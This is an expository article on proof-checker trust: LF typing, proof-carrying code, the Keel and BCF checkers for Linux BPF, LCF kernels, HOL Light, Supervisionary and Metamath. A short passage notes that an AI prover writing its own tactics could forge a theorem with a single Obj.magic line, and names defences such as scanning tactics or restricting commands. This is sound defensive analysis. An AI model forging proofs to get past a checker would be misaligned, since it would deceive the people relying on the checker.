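| 3 | $\mathsf{intro}_{B,A}$ | $(\mathsf{pf}(B) \to \mathsf{pf}(A)) \to \mathsf{pf}(B \Rightarrow A)$ | declared rule |
| 4 | $\mathsf{intro}_{B,A}(\lambda q.\,p)$ | $\mathsf{pf}(B \Rightarrow A)$ | line 3 applied to line 2 |
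| 5 | $\lambda p.\,\mathsf{intro}_{B,A}(\lambda q.\,p)$ | $\mathsf{pf}(A) \to \mathsf{pf}(B \Rightarrow A)$ | function, from line 4 |
| 6 | $\mathsf{intro}_{A,\,B \Rightarrow A}$ | $(\mathsf{pf}(A) \to \mathsf{pf}(B \Rightarrow A)) \to \mathsf{pf}(A \Rightarrow (B \Rightarrow A))$ | declared rule |
| 7 | the whole term | $\mathsf{pf}(A \Rightarrow (B \Rightarrow A))$ | line 6 applied to line 5 |

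Finally, the checker compares the type in line 7 with the theorem the author claimed, and they match. If the author had written $q$ in place of the last $p$, line 2 would have had the type $\mathsf{pf}(B) \to \mathsf{pf}(B)$. The rule in line 3 doesn't take an argument of that type, so the checker would have rejected the term at line 4.

The checker doesn't need to search for a typing rule, because the form of each term determines which one applies. The prover has to choose a rule of the logic at every step, and on harder theorems it also has to invent lemmas. Appel and colleagues add that, because of results by Gödel and Turing, no prover of limited size can be general enough, so developers can always extend a prover to prove more. These extensions don't require a larger checker.

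### Where a small checker can go wrong

A checker can get substitution wrong even when the typing rules look simple. For every whole number $x$, there is a whole number $y$ different from $x$. A proof may replace $x$ with any whole number, including one named $y$. If the checker simply replaces $x$ with $y$, it produces "there is a $y$ different from $y$", which is false. To avoid this, it must first rename the $y$ in the original statement.

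Checkers also have to determine when two types are equal. A function may require a proof that $2+2$ is even and be given a proof that $4$ is even. Most checkers compute both expressions and compare the results, so an error in the computation can become an error in the logic. Appel and colleagues let their checker confirm single sums, products and divisions of 32-bit numbers, such as $456 + 25 = 481$. This added 55 lines of code but spared them millions of lines of axioms. Numbers in their logic have no upper limit, so if the checker had let $4{,}294{,}967{,}295 + 1$ wrap around to 0, it would have accepted a false statement. Metamath, a system with especially small checkers, avoids this danger by keeping such computation out of the checker.

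LF keeps values, types and the classes of types strictly apart. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq let types be values too, so every type needs a type. They can't have a type of all types that includes itself, because a version of Russell's paradox would then make every statement provable. Instead they sort types into numbered *universes*, each of which belongs to a higher one. The kernel has to check that these levels are consistent in every definition, including definitions that leave the level open.

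Lean and Coq also let users define *inductive types* by listing the ways to build their values. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Suppose someone defines a type $T$ whose values all have the form $c(f)$, where $f$ is a function from $T$ to $\mathsf{False}$, the proposition with no proofs. We can then define a function $g$ from $T$ to $\mathsf{False}$ that takes a value $t = c(f)$ and returns $f(t)$. So $c(g)$ is a value of $T$, and $g(c(g))$ proves $\mathsf{False}$, from which every other statement follows. The kernel must therefore reject the definition of $T$, and a missing case in the code that checks for such definitions can make the whole system unsound.

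### Proof-carrying code

The first use of proof objects in security was *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. The recipient wants to run a program from an untrusted sender, but requires it to meet a condition, such as accessing only its own memory. The recipient's *verification-condition generator* produces a formula from the machine code that is true only if the code meets the requirement. The sender supplies a proof of the formula. If the checker accepts it, the recipient can run the code without trusting the sender or the sender's compiler.

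Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted about 26,000 trusted lines in one version of Necula's system. These included 23,000 lines in the generator, only 1,400 in the proof checker, and 700 lines of axioms about the types in compiled programs. Researchers had shown that one typing rule of SpecialJ, a Java system built on the scheme, was unsound. If an axiom is unsound, even a correct checker can accept a proof that an unsafe program is safe.

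Appel and colleagues removed the generator and these axioms from the trusted base. They stated the theorem directly about machine code, and whoever wanted to use a typing rule had to prove it first. Let $r$ be the contents of a processor's registers and $m$ the contents of its memory, and write $(r,m) \mapsto (r',m')$ if executing one instruction leads from the first state to the second. Instructions that are illegal or touch forbidden memory have no next state. A state is then safe if the machine can never get stuck:

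$$\mathit{safe}(r,m) \;\equiv\; \forall r',m'.\ (r,m) \mapsto^{*} (r',m') \Rightarrow \exists r'',m''.\ (r',m') \mapsto (r'',m''),$$

where $\mapsto^{*}$ means any number of steps.

The trusted base came to 2,668 lines. The checker, written in C, took up 803 of them and concerned Pollack's first question. The other 1,865 were definitions and axioms, which concerned his second. More than half of the definitions described what the instructions of a Sparc processor do. Omitting an instruction would only make the checker reject safe programs that used it, but describing one wrongly might make it accept an unsafe program.

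Only 167 lines of the C program checked types and compared terms. The parser took up 428 lines, but without it people would have had to read the definitions as a graph of 22,270 nodes. The researchers used no library functions. To avoid trusting about 5,000 more lines of software that fills in missing types, they rewrote the definitions with every type stated, which added only 124 lines.

The compiled checker consisted of about 3,900 machine instructions. Appel and colleagues thought a determined person could compare these with the C code and so avoid trusting the compiler. Pollack had considered it unlikely that a compiler bug would make a checker accept a false proof. Appel and colleagues replied that in proof-carrying code, an adversary can study the checker and its compiler, then design a proof that exploits a bug in either. They could also run each proof through a second checker, as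 Lean users can today. But a second checker covers only the C program, which was less than a third of the trusted base, and nobody had written the definitions a second time.

### Smaller proofs

The early prototype's proofs could be 1,000 times as large as their programs. Necula's first proofs had been about four times as large as the program, and his later ones about an eighth as large. The last figure excludes type descriptions that the sender had to transmit separately.

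Wu and colleagues made proofs smaller by having the sender transmit the repetitive part once. They explain this with a toy language in which a program is safe if its result is even. The sender supplies rules such as "even plus even is even", each with a proof from the definitions, and the checker verifies these proofs before using the rules. Given the program "let $x = 4$; let $y = x + 8$; $x + y$", the checker establishes that $x$ is even, then $y$, then the sum. It never constructs the full proof, but the proofs of the rules guarantee that one exists.

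For real machine code, the sender also has to supply a hint with each program, because the code alone doesn't show the types of its variables. The checker doesn't need to trust the hint, since a wrong one can only make it fail to find a proof. The hints came to about 30 tokens per machine instruction. The proofs of the rules relied on a mathematical model of about 100,000 lines, but the sender had to transmit these proofs only after substantial changes to the compiler. The system added just 366 lines to the trusted base, mainly for an interpreter that applies the rules. It took 2.19 seconds to check a program of 1,816 instructions. Because the interpreter couldn't reuse memory, checking much larger programs would have required more trusted code.

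### Keel

Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the core of the operating system for jobs such as processing network traffic. This core is called the kernel, but is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Before Linux runs a BPF program, a built-in verifier checks that it is safe. The verifier often rejects safe programs because its analysis is crude.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first piece is $u$ bytes long, where $u$ is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position $u$ and takes up at most the remaining $800 - u$ bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second piece's start and length each lie between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600.

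An earlier project called BCF fixed this with a form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition $C$, it writes down the formula

$$\varphi = P \wedge \neg C,$$

where $P$ describes how the program reached that point. If no values satisfy $\varphi$, the operation is safe. A solver outside the Linux kernel looks for a proof of this and returns it as a certificate, which a checker inside the kernel verifies. The certificate for the buffer example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

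Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which had about 5,000 lines of C. That is 2.6 per thousand lines, close to Wiedijk's figure for ordinary production software. The checker did not check some steps in a certificate. One faulty rule replaced the comparison $y \cdot a < x \cdot a$ with a condition on the order of $y$ and $x$ and the sign of $a$. This is correct for whole numbers, but computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, and 8-bit signed numbers only run from −128 to 127. If $y = 64$, $a = 2$ and $x = 0$, the product $64 \cdot 2$ wraps around to −128, which makes the comparison true and the rule's replacement false. Cai and colleagues used this flaw to forge a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted for every formula.

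Keel is their replacement for this checker, with proofs in Lean. The main theorem is that if Keel accepts a certificate, then no assignment of values satisfies $\varphi$. The proof shows that every conclusion the checker draws follows from $\varphi$, because each of the 50 kinds of step preserves this property. An accepted certificate ends with "false", and if "false" follows from $\varphi$, nothing can satisfy $\varphi$. One kind of step looks up algebraic identities in a table of 164 entries, each with a separate proof. The researchers discovered the wrap-around bug while attempting one of these proofs.

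This theorem is about a checker written as a Lean function, which can't run inside the Linux kernel. The researchers therefore described a small subset of C in Lean, rewrote the checker in that subset, and proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that the C version has no undefined behaviour and frees all the memory it allocates, even when an allocation fails.

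An attacker could still send a small certificate that takes enormously long to check. At the start Keel sets two budgets, one for work and one for memory, which grow in proportion to the combined size $B$ of the certificate and the formula. It deducts from them before any operation whose cost depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if too little remains. Cai and colleagues proved that the running time $T$ and the memory $M$ satisfy

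$$T \le R \cdot W_T(B) = O(B) \quad\text{and}\quad M \le W_M(B) = O(B),$$

where $W_T$ and $W_M$ are the initial budgets and $R$ is a constant. $T$ counts steps of an abstract machine, so the theorem doesn't promise a particular number of milliseconds. In their tests, no certificate ran out of budget, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall.

Keel's C code is about 6,600 lines, longer than the checker it replaces, but nobody has to read it to trust it. The researchers list what must still be trusted, including the Linux verifier that writes $\varphi$; the definitions of bit arithmetic, of their version of C and of the Linux functions that Keel calls; a 268-line program that prints the C code; and the C compiler. Lean's kernel belongs on this list too, since it checked all the proofs. If the Linux verifier writes the wrong formula, Keel may correctly accept a proof of it and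 let an unsafe program run.

Cai and colleagues used the AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs, including the more than 65,000 lines that connect the C code to the Lean checker and limit the resources it uses. They rely on Lean to catch any mistakes. But as in the Signal project, AI also helped to develop parts of the trusted base, in this case the formal version of C and the program that prints it. The researchers proved that the formal version of C agrees with the definition of C in CompCert, which is some further evidence that it is correct. The printer has no such proof, so somebody has to read its 268 lines.

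## The LCF architecture: theorems as a protected data type

Keel's certificate for the 800-byte buffer had only 33 steps, but proofs of substantial theorems can have many millions, and a separate checker needs a stored copy of every step. Many proof assistants carry out each step when the user's program requests it and store only the resulting theorem. Nobody can inspect the proof afterwards, so the kernel must ensure that no other part of the system can produce a theorem.

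### Milner's memory problem

Robin Milner developed the proof checker LCF ("Logic for Computable Functions") at Stanford in 1972, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. It stored whole proofs, which kept filling the memory. Its PDP-10 computer, which dozens of researchers shared, could address little more than 1 MB, according to Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). Users also could not add their own proof commands.

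Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept only the theorems. Gordon compared it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the rest. Without the proof, the system needed another way to distinguish a proved statement from one that a user had merely typed in. Milner solved this with a new programming language, ML, which gave theorems their own type, `thm`. The preface to the 1979 Edinburgh LCF book, which Paulson (2012) quotes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, explains that only inferences can compute values of this type. The system could therefore discard whole proofs, which had "tended to clog up the working space".

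### A kernel in a few lines of ML

`thm` is an *abstract data type*, which means the language hides its internal structure from all code outside the module that defines it. Other code can store theorems and pass them around, but can create them only by calling the functions the module exports. The sketch below uses OCaml, a modern dialect of ML. A theorem is a *sequent* $\Gamma \vdash p$, where $\Gamma$ is a list of hypotheses and $p$ is a conclusion that follows from them.

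```ocaml
module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume     : formula -> thm
  val discharge  : formula -> thm -> thm
  val mp         : thm -> thm -> thm
  val generalise : variable -> thm -> thm
  val hyps       : thm -> formula list
  val concl      : thm -> formula
end = struct
  type thm = Sequent of formula list * formula

  let assume p = Sequent ([p], p)

  let discharge p (Sequent (gamma, q)) =
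    Sequent (remove p gamma, Implies (p, q))

  let mp (Sequent (gamma, r)) (Sequent (delta, p)) =
    match r with
    | Implies (p', q) when p' = p -> Sequent (union gamma delta, q)
    | _ -> failwith "mp"

  let generalise x (Sequent (gamma, p)) =
    if List.exists (occurs_free x) gamma then failwith "generalise"
    else Sequent (gamma, Forall (x, p))

  let hyps  (Sequent (gamma, _)) = gamma
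  let concl (Sequent (_, p)) = p
end
```

The part between `sig` and the first `end` lists everything that outside code can use. It includes `thm` but not `Sequent`, so the compiler rejects any outside program that tries to build a theorem directly. The function `mp` (modus ponens) takes theorems $p \Rightarrow q$ and $p$ and returns $q$, after checking that the two copies of $p$ match. `generalise` turns a statement about $x$ into one about every $x$, as long as no hypothesis mentions $x$. Without that check, a user could assume that $x$ is even, conclude that every number is even, and discharge the assumption to get "if $x$ is even, then every number is even". Setting $x = 2$ would then prove that 3 is even. The helpers `remove`, `union` and `occurs_free` are also part of the kernel, because a bug in any of them could allow a false theorem to be proved.

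To prove "A implies (B implies A)", the user runs

```ocaml
discharge a (discharge b (assume a))
```

The innermost call returns $A \vdash A$, the next returns $A \vdash B \Rightarrow A$, and the last returns $\vdash A \Rightarrow (B \Rightarrow A)$. The nested expression has the same shape as the theorem's proof term in LF. An LF checker reads that term as data, whereas here the computer executes the expression, and afterwards only the final sequent remains in memory.

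Every theorem comes from a call to one of the four rules, and any theorems passed to that call came from earlier calls. So if `assume` always returns a valid sequent, and the other three return valid sequents whenever their inputs are valid, then every value of type `thm` is valid.

The argument holds whatever code makes the calls. LCF users write *tactics*, programs that take a goal and try to reduce it to simpler ones, and a tactic may be three lines long or consult an AI model. Suppose someone writes a tactic to fake a proof of a false statement $F$. If it uses `Sequent`, it won't compile. If it calls `assume`, it gets $F \vdash F$, which still lists $F$ as a hypothesis. If it passes mismatched theorems to `mp`, the call fails. A tactic can still run forever. It can also return a valid theorem other than the one requested, so the user has to compare the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion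 with the original goal.

### HOL Light's ten rules

The best-known small kernel of this type belongs to HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote in OCaml. The kernel is a single file, and the version in Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012) has 671 lines. pqnelson's *HOL Light* counts 396 lines of code, 148 of comments and 128 blank ones in a version from September 2016. Wiedijk's figure of about 700 therefore includes comments and blank lines, and a reader looking for bugs has about 400 lines of code to check.

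Harrison's overview, *HOL Light*, lists ten primitive rules for a logic with just one basic logical constant, equality. Slides from ITP School (2023) write most of them out:

| Rule | From | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | nothing | $\vdash t = t$ |
| TRANS | $\Gamma \vdash s = t$ and $\Delta \vdash t = u$ | $\Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash s = u$ |
| MK_COMB | $\Gamma \vdash s = t$ and $\Delta \vdash u = v$ | $\Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash s(u) = t(v)$ |
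| ABS | $\Gamma \vdash s = t$, with $x$ not free in $\Gamma$ | $\Gamma \vdash (\lambda x.\,s) = (\lambda x.\,t)$ |
| BETA | nothing | $\vdash (\lambda x.\,t)\,x = t$ |
| ASSUME | nothing | $p \vdash p$ |
| EQ_MP | $\Gamma \vdash p = q$ and $\Delta \vdash p$ | $\Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash q$ |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | $\Gamma \vdash p$ and $\Delta \vdash q$ | $(\Gamma - \{q\}) \cup (\Delta - \{p\}) \vdash p = q$ |
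| INST | $\Gamma \vdash p$ | the same, with terms in place of free variables |
| INST_TYPE | $\Gamma \vdash p$ | the same, with types in place of type variables |

Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, believes that the kernel needs all of these except TRANS, which follows from the others. Suppose we have $\Gamma \vdash s = t$ and $\Delta \vdash t = u$. Equality is a function, so "$s = t$" is the function "$s =$" applied to $t$. REFL states that this function equals itself, and combining that with $t = u$ by MK_COMB gives

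$$\Delta \vdash (s = t) = (s = u).$$

EQ_MP then turns $s = t$ into $s = u$. Harrison presumably kept TRANS because proofs use it constantly and one step is faster than three.

HOL Light defines "and", "or" and the other connectives from equality. "True" is the statement $(\lambda p.\,p) = (\lambda p.\,p)$, which REFL proves. The conjunction $p \wedge q$ is the statement

$$(\lambda f.\, f\,p\,q) = (\lambda f.\, f\,\top\,\top),$$

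where $\top$ is "true". In other words, no function can tell the pair $p, q$ from a pair of truths. And $p \Rightarrow q$ means that $p \wedge q$ equals $p$. The sketch's `mp` is therefore an ordinary program outside HOL Light's kernel, and a bug in it can't make a false theorem.

The logic also has three axioms. One implies that functions with the same values are equal, and another implies that an infinite type exists. The third concerns an extra constant $\varepsilon$, which picks a value with a given property whenever one exists.

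Users can extend the logic with definitions. They can introduce a constant $c$ with the theorem $c = t$, but only if $t$ has no free variables. If the kernel allowed $c = x$, INST would give both $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, and therefore $0 = 1$. Users can also define a new type from the values of an existing type that have some property. They must first prove that at least one value has it, because the logic assumes that no type is empty. The kernel also exports `new_axiom`, which accepts any proposition without proof and adds it to a list. Anyone who receives a HOL Light theorem has to check that list, because whoever proved it may have added "false" as an axiom.

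### What joins the kernel in the trusted base

The hidden constructor protects theorems only if the programming language enforces the hiding. Mulligan explains in *All watched over by machines of loving grace* that the kernel and the tactics run in the same process, so soundness depends on ML's type system. The ML compiler and runtime are therefore also part of the trusted base. If the runtime had a fault like the one fuzzing found in Lean's runtime, a tactic might be able to overwrite a theorem in memory.

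Some languages let programmers bypass the types on purpose. OCaml has a function called `Obj.magic` that relabels a value of any type as any other type, without a check. Outside the kernel, a user can declare a type with the same layout as `thm`, build a fake sequent and relabel it:

```ocaml
type fake = Fake of formula list * formula
let forged : Kernel.thm = Obj.magic (Fake ([], falsity))
```

Older versions of OCaml let programs change the characters of an existing string. HOL Light stores constant names as strings, so a program could rename a constant inside a finished theorem. Tactics that call C code can overwrite any data in the prover's memory.

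Other languages have different loopholes. In Python, a programmer can define a subclass of an existing type whose instances compare equal to everything. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a Python teaching system whose checker guards against this by accepting only the exact original types. The system checks stored proofs rather than relying on the LCF design, so the problem isn't limited to LCF.

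The argument for soundness also assumes that everything used to derive a theorem exists before the theorem does. Isabelle, another proof assistant in the LCF tradition, runs proofs in parallel on several processor cores by letting one proof rely on the promised result of another that is still running. A commenter on Hacker News had heard that in the first version a promise could depend on itself, which allowed a proof of "false". This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a change that speeds up a kernel can break an unwritten assumption.

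Users read even a valid theorem through a program that prints it. Mulligan points out that this program is usually outside the kernel, but users still trust it to show what the system proved.

### Compared with stored proofs

Paulson wrote in 2022 that proofs had grown as fast as computer memory since the PDP-10, and that it was still not difficult to run out on a 32 GB machine. If a calculation rewrites an expression a million times, a proof object has to record a million steps, whereas an LCF kernel creates a million theorems in turn and can reuse the memory of each as soon as the next exists. A commenter on Hacker News guessed that the saving is only a constant factor. That seems too low for such a calculation, but it may be about right for a library of short lemmas, because systems with proof objects need to hold only one proof in memory at a time.

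LCF makes independent checking harder because somebody who doubts a theorem has no proof file to examine. They can rerun the author's program on the same kernel, but that won't help if they doubt the kernel. Developers can solve this by making each rule log its steps. *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* describes using this method to extract HOL Light's core library in a form that related proof assistants can use. The log is a proof object and takes up the usual storage space, but only people who want one have to make it.

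Audits become harder with time because a value of type `thm` disappears when the process ends. An auditor ten years later has to rerun the old program, possibly with an old compiler, an old library and whatever solvers it called. With a proof object, the auditor needs only a description of the format and a checker for it. People may need such audits more often as proofs become too long to read, since future sceptics will have to run a checker too. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the AI model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day later.

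Proof objects are also safer against hostile code. If an LCF tactic gets around the type system, it can forge a theorem and leave no proof steps to inspect, because the system doesn't record them. Engineers can check a proof object on a clean machine where none of the prover's code has run. This matters for AI provers that write their own tactics, since a single line with `Obj.magic` can forge a theorem. Engineers can scan the tactics for such features, or restrict the model to sending a fixed set of commands to the proof assistant, with no ML code of its own.

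### Paulson's case against proof objects

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, thinks LCF made proof objects unnecessary fifty years ago. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) notes that Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) treat all proofs of a proposition as equal, so later mathematics can't depend on which proof the system found. He considers it "nuts" to spend tens of megabytes on proof objects at a time when memory is scarce. His argument shows that the logic doesn't need the stored proof, but a sceptic still needs it to check the theorem with a different program.

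Paulson would rather give sceptics a proof they can read. He argues that mathematicians who distrust computers gain little from a protected data type or an independent checker, because both are computer programs. A readable proof with its intermediate statements written out can also reveal a wrong definition, because the steps will differ from what a reader expects.

Paulson made a further criticism in July 2026, after Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs and might have more. But he thought that systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel", as commenters on Hacker News quoted him.

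HOL Light and Lean handle recursive definitions differently. No function on the natural numbers satisfies $f(n) = f(n) + 1$, so a system that accepted this equation as a definition could prove $0 = 1$. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel has to prove that a suitable function exists before defining it. If that program has a bug, the definition fails. Lean's kernel has its own rules for inductive types and for computing with the recursive functions built on them, so a bug in those rules can make every statement provable.

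The Lean and Rocq kernels do long calculations themselves because a proof object that spelled out every step would be enormous. Commenters on Hacker News added that users of these systems want proofs to contain programs that run, though one commenter doubted that anybody really extracts programs from proofs. Proof objects and large kernels are also less closely linked than Paulson suggests. Metamath stores every proof and has some of the smallest checkers, and HOL Light's kernel needs no rules for recursion even when OpenTheory logs its proofs. Large kernels seem to result mostly from building computation into the logic.

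Some readers of Paulson's April post replied that he had misunderstood Lean. One of them wrote that Lean's kernel checks a theorem's proof once and never reads it again. Lean proofs can also be checked by independent kernels, such as nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean, which appear in a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers. These kernels need the full proofs, which Lean keeps in its compiled library files. So Lean's kernel, like LCF's, doesn't need to retain a proof after checking it, but Lean still uses the storage that Paulson objects to, which makes independent checking possible.

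### Supervisionary

An operating system also runs untrusted programs next to a trusted kernel, but it separates them with hardware privilege levels and private memory, and the programs can be written in any language. Mulligan built a proof-assistant kernel called Supervisionary on the same principle, for a version of HOL Light's logic.

The user's program runs in a virtual machine for WebAssembly, a portable set of machine instructions, and can't reach the memory where the kernel keeps its formulas and theorems. The program refers to them by *handles*, which are plain numbers. To prove $\Gamma \vdash \neg p$, for instance, it makes a system call with the handle of a theorem $\Gamma, p \vdash \bot$ (where $\bot$ is "false") and the handle of $p$. The kernel looks up both, checks that they fit the rule, stores the new theorem and returns its handle. A program can make up a handle, but it will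 either refer to a theorem the kernel has already proved or refer to nothing, in which case the call fails. `Obj.magic` couldn't forge a theorem here, and a tactic written in C could corrupt only its own memory.

Supervisionary's kernel never changes or deletes anything it has stored, because a program that could alter the stored definition of $\bot$ could prove anything. It therefore loses some of the memory savings that Milner achieved. Mulligan reduces memory use by storing identical objects only once, and describes but hasn't implemented a way to remove unused ones.

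Supervisionary's kernel has about 6,600 lines of Rust, compared with about 3,100 lines of ML for Isabelle's. Much of the difference comes from separate rules for each logical connective, which Mulligan could replace with definitions from equality, as in HOL Light. The virtual machine and the Rust compiler are also part of the trusted base, and a memory error in the kernel's own code could still corrupt a theorem. Users also have to trust the library that makes the system calls, since a malicious one could fake the kernel's responses without calling it.

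Mulligan suggests extending the kernel so that programs need proofs to act. Before opening a file, a program would have to supply the handle of a theorem that the action obeys the current security policy. The kernel would write that theorem's statement itself, using the program's actual state at that moment. A program could also switch from policy $p$ to a stricter policy $q$ by proving that $q$ allows nothing that $p$ forbids:

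$$\forall w, k, c.\ \ q(w,k,c) \Rightarrow p(w,k,c),$$

where $w$ is the state of the program, $k$ the state of the kernel and $c$ the requested call. Proof-carrying code settles such questions before the program starts, whereas this scheme would check each action as it happened, like Anderson's reference monitor. He hasn't built this part, and it could be slow, because a program might need an unlimited amount of reasoning before it could open a single file.

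## The smallest proof checkers, and checkers that are themselves proved correct

A proof checker can be even smaller than HOL Light's kernel. Raph Levien wrote a complete checker for another proof language, Metamath, in about 300 lines of Python. Those lines include the code for reading proof files, which HOL Light keeps outside its kernel. The precise specification of the Metamath language is about four pages long, according to Metamath's home page.

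The checker, which Metamath users call a verifier, can be this small because it has no built-in logic. Users write the axioms, the rules of inference and the grammar of formulas into the same file as the proofs. The verifier's main operation is *substitution*, which replaces variables with expressions, as when $a + b = b + a$ becomes $5 + 3 = 3 + 5$.

### Substitution on a stack

Norman Megill, who created the language, and David A. Wheeler explain the method in the Metamath book with a proof that $t = t$. They use a tiny theory of arithmetic that has only zero, addition and two axioms:

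$$(t + 0) = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad t = r \to (t = s \to r = s).$$

The second axiom means that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. If we replace $t$ in it with $t + 0$, and both $r$ and $s$ with $t$, it becomes

$$(t+0) = t \to ((t+0) = t \to t = t).$$

The first axiom supplies the condition $(t+0) = t$ both times, which leaves $t = t$.

In the Metamath version, every statement has a label. "Wff" stands for "well-formed formula", and $\vdash$ marks a formula as an axiom or as proved.

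| Label | Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `tt` | term $t$ | nothing |
| `tze` | term $0$ | nothing |
| `tpl` | term $(t + r)$ | terms for $t$ and $r$ |
| `weq` | wff $t = r$ | terms for $t$ and $r$ |
| `wim` | wff $(P \to Q)$ | wffs for $P$ and $Q$ |
| `a1` | $\vdash (t = r \to (t = s \to r = s))$ | terms for $t$, $r$ and $s$ |
| `a2` | $\vdash (t + 0) = t$ | a term for $t$ |
| `mp` | $\vdash Q$ | wffs for $P$ and $Q$, then $\vdash P$ and $\vdash (P \to Q)$ |

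The proof is a list of 34 labels. The verifier reads them in order and keeps its results on a *stack*, a list that it changes only at the top. The first five labels are `tt tze tpl tt weq`. The verifier puts "term $t$" and "term $0$" on the stack. At `tpl` it takes both off, substitutes $t$ for $t$ and $0$ for $r$, and puts back "term $(t + 0)$". It then adds another "term $t$", and `weq` combines the top two entries into "wff $(t+0) = t$". The whole run looks like this:

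| Line | Labels | Result on top of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tt tze tpl tt weq` | wff $(t+0) = t$ |
| 2 | `tt tt weq` | wff $t = t$ |
| 3 | `tt a2` | $\vdash (t+0) = t$ |
| 4 | `tt tze tpl tt weq` | wff $(t+0) = t$ |
| 5 | `tt tze tpl tt weq tt tt weq wim` | wff $((t+0) = t \to t = t)$ |
| 6 | `tt a2` | $\vdash (t+0) = t$ |
| 7 | `tt tze tpl tt tt a1` | $\vdash ((t+0) = t \to ((t+0) = t \to t = t))$ |
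| 8 | `mp` | $\vdash ((t+0) = t \to t = t)$ |
| 9 | `mp` | $\vdash t = t$ |

The first `mp` removes the results of lines 4 to 7. Lines 4 and 5 determine what replaces $P$ and $Q$. The verifier makes these replacements in $\vdash P$ and $\vdash (P \to Q)$ and checks that the results match lines 6 and 7 symbol by symbol. They do, so it adds $\vdash Q$. The second `mp` does the same with lines 1, 2, 3 and 8. The one remaining entry is the theorem to be proved, so the verifier accepts the proof.

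Only five of the 34 labels (two each of `a2` and `mp`, and one `a1`) are steps of the ordinary proof. The other 29 build terms and formulas, so the verifier doesn't have to parse any. In a 2020 discussion, *Simple substitution in Metamath*, a reader noticed that line 7 fits the pattern $(P \to Q)$ in two ways. $P$ could also be the fragment "$(t+0) = t \to ((t+0) = t$", with "$t = t)$" as $Q$. Mario Carneiro, who develops several Metamath tools, replied that the first two of `mp`'s four arguments are the substitutions. Since the fragment can't be built as a wff, a proof can't use the second reading.

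Substitution needs one restriction. Many logics have the axiom $\varphi \to \forall x\,\varphi$, which is true if $\varphi$ does not mention $x$. Replacing $\varphi$ with $x = 0$ would give "if $x$ is 0, then everything is 0". HOL Light's kernel has code to catch such mistakes, whereas a Metamath author attaches a *disjoint-variable condition* to the axiom. Whenever a proof uses the axiom, the verifier makes one list of the variables in the expression that replaces $x$ and another of those in the expression that replaces $\varphi$. It rejects the step if the lists share a variable, or if the theorem being proved doesn't declare every variable on one list disjoint from every variable on the other.

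The disjointness condition forbids two replacements from sharing variables, but not from having the same value. This surprised Doolittle (2022), in *Why does this verify?*, who had written the axiom $x \neq y$ with the condition that $x$ and $y$ are disjoint, and found that Megill's verifier accepted a proof of $0 \neq 0$. The axiom was wrong, but the verifier was right to accept the proof, because $0$ contains no variables and so the two replacements share none.

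A verifier that only copies and compares symbols can be fast. Metamath's main library, set.mm, builds mathematics from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and now has over 40,000 proofs. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) reports that Megill's original C program, metamath-exe, checked the library as it then stood in about 8 seconds, and that the fastest Metamath verifier took about 0.9 seconds.

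### What the verifier leaves unchecked

The verifier doesn't check that the grammar is unambiguous. Suppose an author leaves out the parentheses around implications. The string $\bot \to \bot \to \bot$, where $\bot$ means "false", is provable when read as $\bot \to (\bot \to \bot)$. A later step can then use the same string as $(\bot \to \bot) \to \bot$. Since $\bot \to \bot$ is also provable, `mp` gives $\bot$.

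It doesn't check definitions either, because it treats them as axioms. Wheeler's *Improved definition checking of set.mm, and df-sbc no longer an exception* reproduces a definition that Wolf Lammen wrote in 2019 to try to defeat the checks. It defines a symbol `BustVerifier`, which has no variables, as equivalent to $x = y$. For any $y$ there is some $x$ equal to it, so `BustVerifier` must be true. But then any two things are equal, which contradicts set theory. HOL Light's kernel would have rejected this definition because the right-hand side has free variables.

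Metamath users rely on a separate program to check definitions. nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes the program's rules as more complicated than the verifier's single rule, and notes that it works only for databases like set.mm. Anyone who relies on a theorem in set.mm therefore has to read the definitions or also trust this program, which the figure of 300 lines does not include.

### Metamath Zero

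Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to close these gaps without losing the speed. It represents formulas as trees, so ambiguous strings can't affect its checking, and it has proper definitions. It also separates statements from proofs. A short `.mm0` text file, meant for human readers, contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorems to be proved, while a binary `.mmb` file contains the proofs. People write proofs in a more convenient language, Metamath One, whose compiler produces the binary file and need not be trusted.

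The trusted base includes the verifier, the `.mm0` file, the program that displays that file and the reader's understanding of it. Carneiro treats the proof file like data from a malicious stranger on the internet, and wants to ensure that no file can make the verifier overwrite its own memory. Like Supervisionary's kernel, the verifier is isolated from the user's code. This is because it runs as a separate process, which protects it unless the operating system lets one process interfere with another.

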